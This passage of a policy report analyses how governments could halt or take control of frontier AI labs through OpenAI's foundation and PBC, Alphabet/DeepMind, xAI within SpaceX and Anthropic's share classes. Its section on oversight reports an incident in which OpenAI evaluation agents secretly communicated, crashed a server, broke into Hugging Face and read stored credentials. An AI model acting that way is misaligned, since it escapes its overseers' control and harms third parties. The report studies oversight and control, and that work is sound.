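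The foundation must give the California attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period begins only when the notice contains every material fact, and a notice that arrives on a Friday evening counts from the next business day. The attorney general can't veto these actions, but the notice period gives him time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and, if he objects, to go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the agreement.

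### Who else can remove directors

OpenAI's own description covers only the foundation's power to replace PBC directors, but shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), citing Article V of the PBC's certificate, explains that this takes a two-thirds shareholder vote. Without the foundation's agreement, however, the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

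The PBC has nine directors, so the other shareholders can remove at most three a year. Removing a majority of five would take them more than twelve months, and the foundation would appoint every replacement in the meantime. If the foundation voted its 22 per cent against a dismissal, about 86 per cent of the remaining shares would have to support the dismissal for it to pass. The other shareholders can therefore remove individual directors but can't take control of the board.

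Even so, *Not For Private Gain* argues that the power weakens the foundation, because investors could remove directors they consider too devoted to the mission. The danger grows as the foundation's shareholding shrinks, since its shares are its main defence in a vote to remove directors.

OpenAI's bylaws of October 2025 also made the chief executive harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis of the change by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Dismissal now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. Before, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, and the board used that power to remove Sam Altman briefly in November 2023. Altman is the only PBC director who works for the company, so dismissing him would take six of the other eight. A government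 with the foundation's board on its side could get round this by having the board replace the PBC's directors first.

### The first year of oversight

OpenAI deliberately gives the foundation and the PBC almost the same board. It argues that the overlap avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned. It describes the result as the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry.

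Critics accept that the foundation has strong formal powers but doubt that its directors are independent enough to use them. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise decisions they helped make. Not For Private Gain warns that if directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the foundation's power to hire and fire them becomes "effectively meaningless". It also counts six foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 lead banking groups that buy OpenAI's services.

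The agreement gave the foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat only on its board. On 9 September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics on the agreement's first anniversary, calls this the bare minimum and says the motive may have been public relations, because the appointment followed a serious safety incident. The timing is weak evidence of that, since the appointment was due within about six weeks anyway, and Christiano's background fits the foundation's remaining job better than another banker's would. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the corporation's board too.

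The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power is the testimony its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had in practice delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. The public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long. Because OpenAI accepted these requests, they don't show what would happen if the company fought an order.

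The larger test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before from disclosures by OpenAI and others. Agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, and OpenAI took roughly a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

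Critics see this as a failure of the oversight that the attorneys general had preserved. OpenAI says the committee is supervising its investigation of the incident, but it has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Either the committee knew and misjudged the risk by letting the evaluations continue, or it didn't know, in which case its power to halt models is of little use unless staff are required to report trouble. The second seems at least as likely, because the committee's members are part-time directors and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Taylor testified that the foundation is a grantmaking organisation and that the PBC does the AI research and "ensures safety". The foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September.

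OpenAI has acted on some of its safety commitments. It paused part of its training when Astra, its next model, approached a critical level of hacking ability, as required by its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. But the framework dates from April 2025 and still does not reflect the company's division into a foundation and a public benefit corporation, so officials who relied on it in an emergency could easily address the wrong board.

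### Halting one model and securing its weights

Suppose the US government learns on a Monday morning that one OpenAI model, already available to customers, can cause serious harm. It wants to cut off customers' access and lock the weights so that nobody can run or copy them. Assume that each copy on a cloud partner's servers needs a separate order. No published work traces such an intervention through OpenAI's companies, so the steps and times below are estimates based on the structure just described.

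If the government enters at the foundation, it needs six of the eleven directors, assuming that decisions take a simple majority. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the government can't gain board seats by buying shares. If the directors agree, the safety committee can tell the PBC to halt the model within a day or so. The agreement covers halting a release, and a cautious lawyer at the PBC might ask whether that includes withdrawing a model already released. The committee could then rely on its broader power to require measures that reduce risk.

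The foundation has no engineers to lock the weights. If the PBC's managers delayed, the foundation's board could vote to replace the PBC's directors. This probably wouldn't trigger the 21 days' notice, because the foundation would still control the PBC. Transferring the foundation's Class N shares to the government would trigger it, so a plan to acquire those shares would start with a wait of at least three weeks, unless the attorney general waived the notice or a federal law overrode it.

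If the foundation's directors refused, the federal government would depend on state officials, who have power over the directors but might not share its view. In Delaware, where OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who here are all of humanity. In California, the attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites court decisions that extend this authority to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Either official could argue in court that the directors were neglecting their duties. A judge might act quickly in an emergency, but the official would have to prove the case against directors who may have honest reasons to disagree, and the dispute could last months.

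Entering at the PBC shortens the route. A federal agency with suitable legal powers could order the company to withdraw the model, as the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models in June 2026. The PBC's management would pass the order to the operating companies, and a cooperative company could withdraw the model within hours. The state attorneys general have less direct power here because they supervise charities, so they reach the PBC mainly through the foundation and its agreements with them.

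If a new law let officials install their own directors on the PBC's board, the foundation could use its Class N shares to dismiss them the same day, so the law would also have to suspend that right. A permanent handover of the weights could count as a sale of material assets, which needs the foundation's approval. Locking the weights where they are would not need that approval.

Entering at OpenAI OpCo is the most direct way to cut off customers, because most of them have contracts with it. An order might take effect the same day. But OpCo is not responsible for the customers of OpenAI Ireland Ltd or the app developers who deal with OpenAI, LLC. European users would probably lose access anyway if their service runs on the same servers, though OpenAI Ireland could argue that an American order didn't bind it. The weights may also belong to another company, which could claim that OpCo's staff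 had no authority to lock them.

Securing the weights would also mean replacing any key that might have leaked, checking access logs and finding every internal copy. This could take engineers days, even if they could close a service in minutes. During the Hugging Face incident, agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents for a week in July, which suggests that officials shouldn't accept a quick assurance that the weights are secure.

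California also has some power at the operating level. Its AI safety law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI wrote a narrower document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with that law, and it applies largely to models that customers use. Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. These investigations may lead to penalties later, but they don't immediately stop a model from running.

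| Entry point | Who has power there | Time to halt the model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors; state attorneys general through the courts | A day or two with consent, perhaps months without | Few staff and no direct access to servers |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Its directors; federal agencies with a suitable law | Hours with cooperation | The foundation can replace the directors |
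| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Its managers and owner; federal agencies; California under SB 53 | Hours with cooperation | Other operating companies, and perhaps the weights |

The quickest plan would probably be to send the halt order to the PBC and all three operating companies simultaneously, and ask the foundation's safety committee to confirm it. The committee's order would give staff an internal reason to comply and make it harder for the PBC to argue that the government had overridden its mission. This plan uses several points of entry even though a single board is in charge. The foundation is the right place to change who commands OpenAI over the following months, but acting through it is a slow way to shut something down.

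### Why a government shareholding would not give command

A government could more easily acquire a stake in OpenAI than take over the company. In June 2026 OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. By July the company had reportedly proposed that several AI developers each give the government a 5 per cent stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50 per cent.

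At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $62 billion. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, perhaps from the foundation. New shares would dilute every investor a little. Taking existing shares from the foundation would put the whole cost on the charity and leave it fewer votes to protect PBC directors from dismissal.

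The table starts from the foundation's estimated 22 per cent and assumes that each ordinary share carries one vote in a dismissal and that the foundation keeps its Class N shares.

| Government's holding | Foundation's ordinary holding | Further votes the government needs to dismiss a director | Directors the government appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, newly issued | 21% | 62% of all votes | None |
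| 5%, from the foundation | 17% | 62% of all votes | None |
| 50%, newly issued | 11% | 17% of all votes | None |
| Every ordinary share | None | None | None |

With 5 per cent, the government would be a minor shareholder and could not block a dismissal alone. With 50 per cent, it could block many decisions that require a shareholder vote, and it could dismiss directors with the support of fewer than half of the other investors outside the foundation. It could still dismiss only three directors a year, and the foundation would choose their successors. Even if the government owned every ordinary share, it could not appoint a director. In the Monday example, none of these holdings would let it order an engineer to lock a file.

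The structure may have been designed with hostile buyers in mind. *Not For Private Gain* cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against an unsolicited bid by Musk. Such rights would work just as well against a government trying to buy control.

A government could ask for more than ordinary shares. The PBC could create a new class of shares with the right to elect some directors, but the foundation would have to approve it, and would have to notify California's attorney general 21 days beforehand if the change reduced the foundation's appointment rights. The foundation could also give up its Class N shares, but its directors would have to explain how surrendering control served the charity's mission, and the attorneys general could challenge that explanation in court. Congress could bypass these requirements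 by passing a statute that gave the government control, and the government then wouldn't need to buy anything.

Shares do bring some influence. Delaware law lets holders of at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. Management would listen to an owner with $62 billion invested, particularly one that also regulates it. But ownership would also give the government a reason not to halt OpenAI's best model, because doing so would reduce the value of its shares. Adam Thierer raises a similar conflict as an objection to public ownership of AI companies in general.

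### What a prospectus would add

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public share sale to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it has not published a prospectus. The company warned that a listing "may be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. On 5 November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company would be ready to list in 2027 but gave no date (Vedomosti 2026, *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году*).

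OpenAI must make the document public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. American rules also require it to attach its certificate, bylaws, most important contracts and a list of significant subsidiaries. These attachments should show where OpCo now sits in the group and what the main cloud agreements allow. They may not name the company that holds the weights, because investors care more about whether the group as a whole owns its technology. The commission already has the draft, so it may know more about OpenAI's structure than the federal officials who would have to write an emergency order.

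A listing would not by itself affect the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm publicly that the foundation's appointment rights and the safety committee's contract will survive it. Any cut to the appointment rights would need the foundation's consent and the 21 days' notice. The safety committee's contract has weaker public protection because OpenAI promised to give California's attorney general any material amendment promptly but did not promise a waiting period.

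A sale of new shares would, however, reduce the foundation's percentage again and make it easier for other investors to gather two-thirds of the votes against a director. Listing the company would also reduce the shareholding needed to sue over the PBC's public purpose. In a listed company, Delaware law allows such a suit by anyone who holds 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At OpenAI's November valuation, 2 per cent would cost $25 billion.

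## Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Shareholders elect the whole board of Alphabet, the listed company that owns Google, and Google's two founders hold just over half of the votes. OpenAI's ordinary shareholders cannot appoint any directors. Alphabet also owns most of the chips and data centres its AI models run on, whereas OpenAI mostly rents them. A government could therefore come closer at Alphabet than at OpenAI to controlling a frontier model through one company. It would also be in charge of Google Search, YouTube, Android and a cloud business.

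### The companies behind the name

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, not a separate company. Google formed it in April 2023 by combining DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, one of its own research teams. *Google DeepMind*, the announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, the chief executives of Google and DeepMind, calls it a unit and mentions no new company. A year later, Google moved its remaining model-building teams into the unit, as Pichai explained in *Building for our AI future*. Officials can't serve an order on a unit, so they would need to know which companies own its property and employ its staff.

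The known chain of ownership has five companies:

1. Alphabet Inc., a Delaware company, has its shares on the stock market.
2. XXVI Holdings Inc., also in Delaware, owns Google and Alphabet's other businesses. (XXVI is 26 in Roman numerals, the number of letters in the alphabet.)
3. Google LLC, a Delaware limited liability company, runs Search, YouTube, Android and Google Cloud.
4. DeepMind Holdings Limited is a British holding company.
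5. DeepMind Technologies Limited is the original London laboratory.

Google (2026) confirmed the first three links in a filing at the US Supreme Court in August. Alphabet created XXVI Holdings in 2017 to separate Google legally from units such as health care and self-driving cars, according to TechCentral's *Google parent creates new holding company, XXVI* (2017). In Britain, the Companies House register entry *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that DeepMind Holdings has had at least 75 per cent of the votes in DeepMind Technologies, and the right to appoint its directors, since November 2019. There may be other companies between Google LLC and DeepMind Holdings.

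The ownership chain can also change. In 2015 Google Ireland Holdings owned the London company, according to DeepMind's accounts for that year. Alphabet can move a subsidiary from one parent to another without asking outside shareholders, so a government's takeover plan could be out of date by the time the government needed it.

American filings would not point an official to DeepMind Technologies in London. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026) lists only XXVI Holdings, Google LLC and Alphabet Capital US LLC. The rules allow a company to leave out subsidiaries that are not financially significant, and DeepMind Technologies is small next to a group with revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025.

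### What the London company has

A British official would probably look up DeepMind Technologies first. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a business that sells research to other Alphabet companies and owns almost nothing.

| Item | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Income, all from research for other group companies | £1,325 million |
| Staff and related costs, charged by other group companies | £1,012 million |
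| Other administrative costs | £102 million |
| Money owed to it by other group companies | £459 million |
| Computers, after depreciation | Nothing |
| Furniture and fittings, after depreciation | £176,000 |

The company has no employees of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for it and charge it for their time. The directors do not name those employers, but they list losing the group's talent as a business risk.

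DeepMind Technologies also gets its money from inside the group. Other Alphabet companies pay it for its research, plus a profit margin, and Google LLC has promised in writing to keep it solvent for at least twelve months. DeepMind also puts cash into a pool shared with the rest of the group.

The accounts show that costs other than staff fell from about £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. The directors attribute the fall to lower charges from other group companies. They do not break the figure down, but computing is the most likely expense of that size for an AI laboratory. If the fall does reflect computing charges, another Alphabet company now pays for the computing directly.

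The legal directors do not run the laboratory. In 2024 there were two, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Yi is also a director of DeepMind Holdings, alongside a regional controller with a Dublin address, according to Companies House's *DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED*. The research leaders report through Google's management. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026 to become chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. He has no separate chief executive title, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's California headquarters the year before, Morris reported in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*.

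A government could replace both directors of DeepMind Technologies by taking over the company's single share. The new directors would control a research contract, furniture and a £459 million claim on Alphabet, but Alphabet could assign the researchers to another company the same day.

### Who owns and serves Gemini

Under Google's terms of service, Google LLC provides Gemini to most users, including those in Britain, and Google Ireland Limited provides it to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Some business customers contract with other Google Cloud companies.

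It is harder to find out who owns the weights. Contracts for research services usually give the results to the customer, which would make another Alphabet company the owner of whatever the London staff produce. The accounts of DeepMind Technologies list no models among its assets, but the company books all research spending as an immediate expense, so a model it did own wouldn't appear there either. According to Medici List's *Alphabet Inc*, a summary of the annual report, Alphabet centralises AI research at the corporate level, but this describes how Alphabet reports its costs, not which company has legal title.

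Public records do not identify who owns Gemini's weights, who employs the London researchers or who holds the access keys. Google LLC is the best guess for who owns the weights, and probably for who holds the keys, since it runs the products and is the main American operating company. The uncertainty matters less than it does at OpenAI while everyone takes orders from Alphabet, because no outside shareholder or foundation could exploit it. But it would matter a great deal if the British and American governments wanted different things.

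Some copies of Alphabet's models are beyond its reach. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, which users had downloaded more than 900 million times by August 2026, according to Pichai and Hassabis. A state that took over the company could not recall those copies. Google also sells a version of Gemini that organisations can run on machines in their own buildings if they can't send their data to an outside data centre. These customers have the hardware, but Google's software restricts what they can do with the model.

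### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

For several years DeepMind's founders tried to put the laboratory in a company that Google would not control. When they sold it to Google in 2014, they obtained promises that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and would set up an ethics board. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that they wanted more than these promises because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

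The proposed structure changed several times. After Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, one idea was to make DeepMind a separate Alphabet business beside Google, as Alphabet did with its self-driving cars. The founders later wanted a "global interest company", which would serve the public as well as investors. Parmy Olson, the journalist who broke the story in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, reported that they eventually settled on a company limited by guarantee, a British form used by many charities that has members instead of shareholders. Alphabet would have kept funding the research and received a licence to the results, with limits on uses such as weapons and surveillance.

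The British company register contains entries that fit this account. DeepMind Labs Limited, a company limited by guarantee, was incorporated on 30 August 2019 and has since been dissolved, according to Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a page of company data. The first officers of DeepMind Holdings took up their posts on the same day. Olson reported that former employees connected the new companies with the planned separation, though the register gives no purpose for either. If they were right, DeepMind Holdings, which now links the laboratory to Alphabet, is what remains of the plan.

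Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind's managers told their staff that April. Fudzilla presumes that Google wanted to keep control of the technology, which Pichai considered key to the company's future. DeepMind's financial dependence on its parent must have weakened its position too. In 2019 the parent had written off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's loans, and the laboratory still earned nearly all its income from the group it wanted to leave. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain.

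Promises that were not backed by a separate company proved weak. In 2016 DeepMind publicly promised never to connect the hospital records it handled for Britain's National Health Service with Google products. Two years later Google announced that it would absorb the health team. DeepMind responded that the hospitals still controlled their data, but the people and software moved to Google. In February 2025 Google also dropped its published pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

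If the separation had gone ahead, a government would have had a smaller company to take over. The new company might have owned the models, employed the researchers and had its own board in London, within easy reach of British law and without Search or YouTube attached. It would have had no shares to buy, so a government would have had to win over its members and directors, a problem similar to the one at OpenAI's foundation. But Alphabet would have supplied the computing power and kept a licensed copy of the models, which Google could have kept running in America after British officials took over the London company. The plan would have made the research easier to control, but it would also have made it harder to control every copy of the models from one place.

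### Entering at Alphabet

Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten, and its Class C shares have none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares, which do not trade on the stock market.

In early 2026 there were roughly 5.8 billion Class A shares, 0.85 billion Class B and 5.4 billion Class C. The Class B shares therefore had 8.5 billion of about 14.3 billion votes. A government that bought every Class A and Class C share would own about 93 per cent of the company but have only 41 per cent of the votes.

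Buying the founders' shares would not give a state voting control of Alphabet. Class B shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold, which cuts their votes by nine-tenths. The founders hold about 0.74 billion Class B shares. After the sale, the total would fall to about 7.6 billion votes, and the buyer would have roughly 10 per cent of them.

A government would get further by persuading Page and Brin to keep their shares and vote for directors it chose. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, so this could take a few weeks, far less time than a contested case against the directors of OpenAI's foundation. But if Page and Brin refused, the government would need a statute suspending their votes, as the Dutch court suspended the votes of Nexperia's owner. That should work at Alphabet because shareholder votes decide who sits on the board.

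Once the government had its directors in place, it could reach nearly everything needed to run and improve a model. Google designs its own AI chips, and Alphabet expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Hassabis told his staff that Google was the only company with everything from infrastructure to applications in-house. A single point of entry suits Alphabet better than OpenAI because the parent can direct each of these parts through companies it owns.

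The objection to entering at Alphabet is that the government would also control the company's other businesses. It could influence which websites billions of people find and which videos YouTube removes. It would acquire the private email of many of its own citizens and of other countries' officials. It would also control Google's stake in Anthropic and the servers on which Google hosts Anthropic's models. Foreign governments would have good reason to restrict Google's products, and American courts would have to consider whether state control of a search engine violated the First Amendment.

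It would also be expensive, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and Alphabet's shareholders, unlike those of a failed bank, own something valuable. According to Morris, investors cut half a trillion dollars from Alphabet's market value on one day in autumn 2026 because they disliked its AI spending plans. News that the government had replaced the board could easily cause a larger fall, and shareholders would demand compensation for the loss.

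Bank officials face a milder version of this when they take over a holding company with businesses unrelated to the crisis. The officials leave the managers of those businesses alone and plan their own exit. A government could do the same at Alphabet by announcing that it would leave Search and YouTube to their managers, but people would have to trust it not to use its power.

It could also split the group, as the FDIC expects to do with parts of a failed bank. The researchers, the weights and some data centres would go into a new company, and the government would hand the rest back. But Google's search summaries, Gemini app and coding tools all depend on Gemini. Google would need a licence to keep using the models, and probably a copy of them, so the split would create a holder of the weights outside the new company.

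### Entering at Google LLC

Alphabet owns XXVI Holdings, which owns Google LLC. Taking control at Google LLC would avoid the stock market and the founders' votes. A statute could transfer XXVI's rights in Google LLC to a government administrator and leave Alphabet's shares and board unchanged. Delaware lets the owners of a limited liability company decide in a private agreement who manages it, so the administrator would first need to see Google LLC's agreement.

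Entering at Google, one level below Alphabet, would probably give the state control of the data centres, the products and the access keys. It would leave out Alphabet's businesses outside Google, such as the self-driving company Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, the AI drug-discovery company that Hassabis runs. But Search, YouTube, Android and Cloud all belong to Google, so entering there would remove very little of what makes Alphabet an awkward target.

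A direct order can be much narrower than a change of control, and a federal court has already issued one to Google LLC that names particular products. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the court in September 2025 barred it from making exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. The court also provided for a technical committee to help enforce the ruling for six years. Google kept its owners, managers and other businesses. Both sides appealed, and the ruling took nearly five years of litigation, so it is not a model for an emergency.

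A takeover order could also apply to property instead of a company. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The secretary made the companies' own presidents the government's operating managers, and the seizure did not cover the firms' other property. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure in June because Congress had not authorised it. With a suitable statute, a government could use the same method to seize the Gemini weights and the clusters that train them without taking Google's other computers. That property would be harder to separate from the rest of the company than a steel mill, because the same data centres also serve Google's other products and its cloud customers.

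An American order that only restricted who may use the models could divide the laboratory. A letter to Google LLC like the one that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models would lock many of the London researchers out of the models they work on, without anyone having to enter a British company.

| Entry point | What comes with it | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Inc. | Every business, including Search, YouTube, Cloud and Waymo | Copies outside the group |
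| Google LLC | Computing power, products and probably the weights and keys | Alphabet's other businesses; any British order against London staff |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | A research contract and a London company | The employment contracts, the computers and perhaps the weights |

### What British law could reach

British ministers would naturally look first to the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them intervene only when someone gains control of a company or an asset in a way that could threaten national security. Gaining control of a company includes crossing 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the shares or votes, or gaining material influence over its policy. For an asset, gaining the right to use it or to direct how others use it is enough. The Act counts source code, algorithms and other valuable information as assets, so model weights probably qualify.

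The Act applies only to transactions from 12 November 2020 onward. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and placed it under DeepMind Holdings in 2019, so ministers cannot use the Act to intervene in either transaction.

Where the Act applies, it gives ministers strong powers. They can block a deal, attach conditions, appoint somebody to supervise a business or order the reversal of a completed purchase. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, which it had taken into full ownership in July 2021, before the Act came into force. Ministers also stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company, although that deal involved no sale of shares.

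That second case suggests a possible route to DeepMind. If DeepMind Technologies owned a new model and transferred it to Google LLC, the transfer might count as gaining control of an asset, even though both companies are in the same group. Ministers could then examine the transfer and perhaps impose conditions on the model's use. But if Google LLC owns the results from the start under the research contract, there is no transfer to examine. The government's power would therefore depend on which company first owns the model, and no public document shows which company that is.

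An American takeover of Alphabet could also let British ministers attach conditions to research in London, because the US government would gain indirect control of a British company. The ministers could not force Google to keep supplying that research with computing power, and Google could cancel the London staff's accounts from California, as Nexperia's headquarters did with its Chinese employees.

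Parliament can act without waiting for a deal. On 12 April 2025 it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day, because the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close its last two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The Act let ministers order the company to keep the furnaces working and take control of its assets if it disobeyed, but the owner kept its shares. A similar law for AI could apply to every company that employs researchers or stores weights in Britain, which would avoid the problem that DeepMind Technologies has so little.

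In a sudden emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary regulations, including regulations that requisition property. The emergency must threaten serious damage, such as loss of life or disruption of essential services, and existing law must be inadequate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers. They might justify shutting down servers during an attack, but they seem unlikely to support months of control over a research programme.

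All of these laws work best on what is physically in the country. Since 2024 Google has let British cloud customers process some Gemini requests entirely on servers in Britain, so the weights of those models are stored there. Officials could seize the servers, but they would probably find encrypted files whose keys are controlled by people in California, and the files might not include the newest model. Switching off the servers would stop only the British service.

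The staff may be Britain's most valuable asset here, but Kavukcuoglu's move to California and the departure of well-known researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that its most important members could leave. Not all of them would welcome a government takeover, either. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, and a state that took over the laboratory for national security reasons would be asking for their help.

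### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, now presents the same problem as Google DeepMind because it is also part of a larger corporate group. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025. In February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI with shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX has since listed on the stock market.

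Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. Before the merger he held about 42 per cent of the company and about 79 per cent of the votes, according to filings with the Federal Communications Commission. The merger and the listing changed those percentages, but he kept control. Alphabet's two founders would need to agree to command a majority, whereas Musk alone could approve or block any attempt to change SpaceX's board by vote.

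A government that entered at SpaceX would acquire the rockets that carry NASA astronauts to the International Space Station and launch American military satellites. It would also run Starlink, a satellite internet service that armies and ships rely on, and X, where politicians of every party campaign. The American government would welcome some of this, since it already depends on SpaceX. Other countries that use Starlink would be buying their communications from the US government.

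The American government owns no part of SpaceX but has a lot of influence over it, as a customer and as the regulator of its launches and satellites. The government also depends on SpaceX. When Musk and President Trump quarrelled in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying crews regularly to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. An official who tried to use SpaceX's contracts to force a decision about Grok would have to expect a similar threat.

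Entry at xAI would be more precise. Press reports said the merger kept xAI as a subsidiary, which would protect SpaceX from xAI's debts. If xAI is still a separate company that employs the engineers and owns the models, a government could take it over, suspend SpaceX's votes in it and leave the rocket business alone. If SpaceX has since merged xAI's staff, contracts and data centres into its own operations, as Google did with DeepMind, there may no longer be a separate AI company to enter.

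## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' company and Washington's measures in 2026

Anthropic has no parent company. Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation, both develops the Claude models and issues the shares that the public can buy. A government would therefore not have to choose a level in a chain of companies, as it would at Alphabet or SpaceX. But two outside bodies, a trust and a private company owned by the founders, choose its directors. In 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic by restricting who could buy and use Claude, without entering any of these three entities.

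### Five classes of share

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class at Anthropic | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
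| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's Class N is almost the opposite of OpenAI's, which lets the foundation appoint the board.

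Founder LLC's members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. The others are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Founder LLC's single Class F share keeps 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many Class A shares Anthropic sells, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, going by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Someone who bought every Class A share, including theirs, would still have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote.

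The business partners' Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent of all the stock outstanding after the listing and Google's at 13.4 per cent. A government that acquired those stakes might therefore gain votes, but only part of the 49.9 per cent.

On top of the $81 billion from the public, suppliers and other technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The new investors gained very little influence over the board, because the public received less than half of the general vote and the private buyers received no vote.

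### Who elects the seven directors

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, so in practice Founder LLC chooses them. The trust has had its four seats since February 2026, when Anthropic was still private.

The trust's majority may be weaker than four to three suggests. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval were withheld, the trust and the founders would have three directors each. The seventh seat would stay empty or go to a compromise candidate, who could decide any vote that split the other six evenly.

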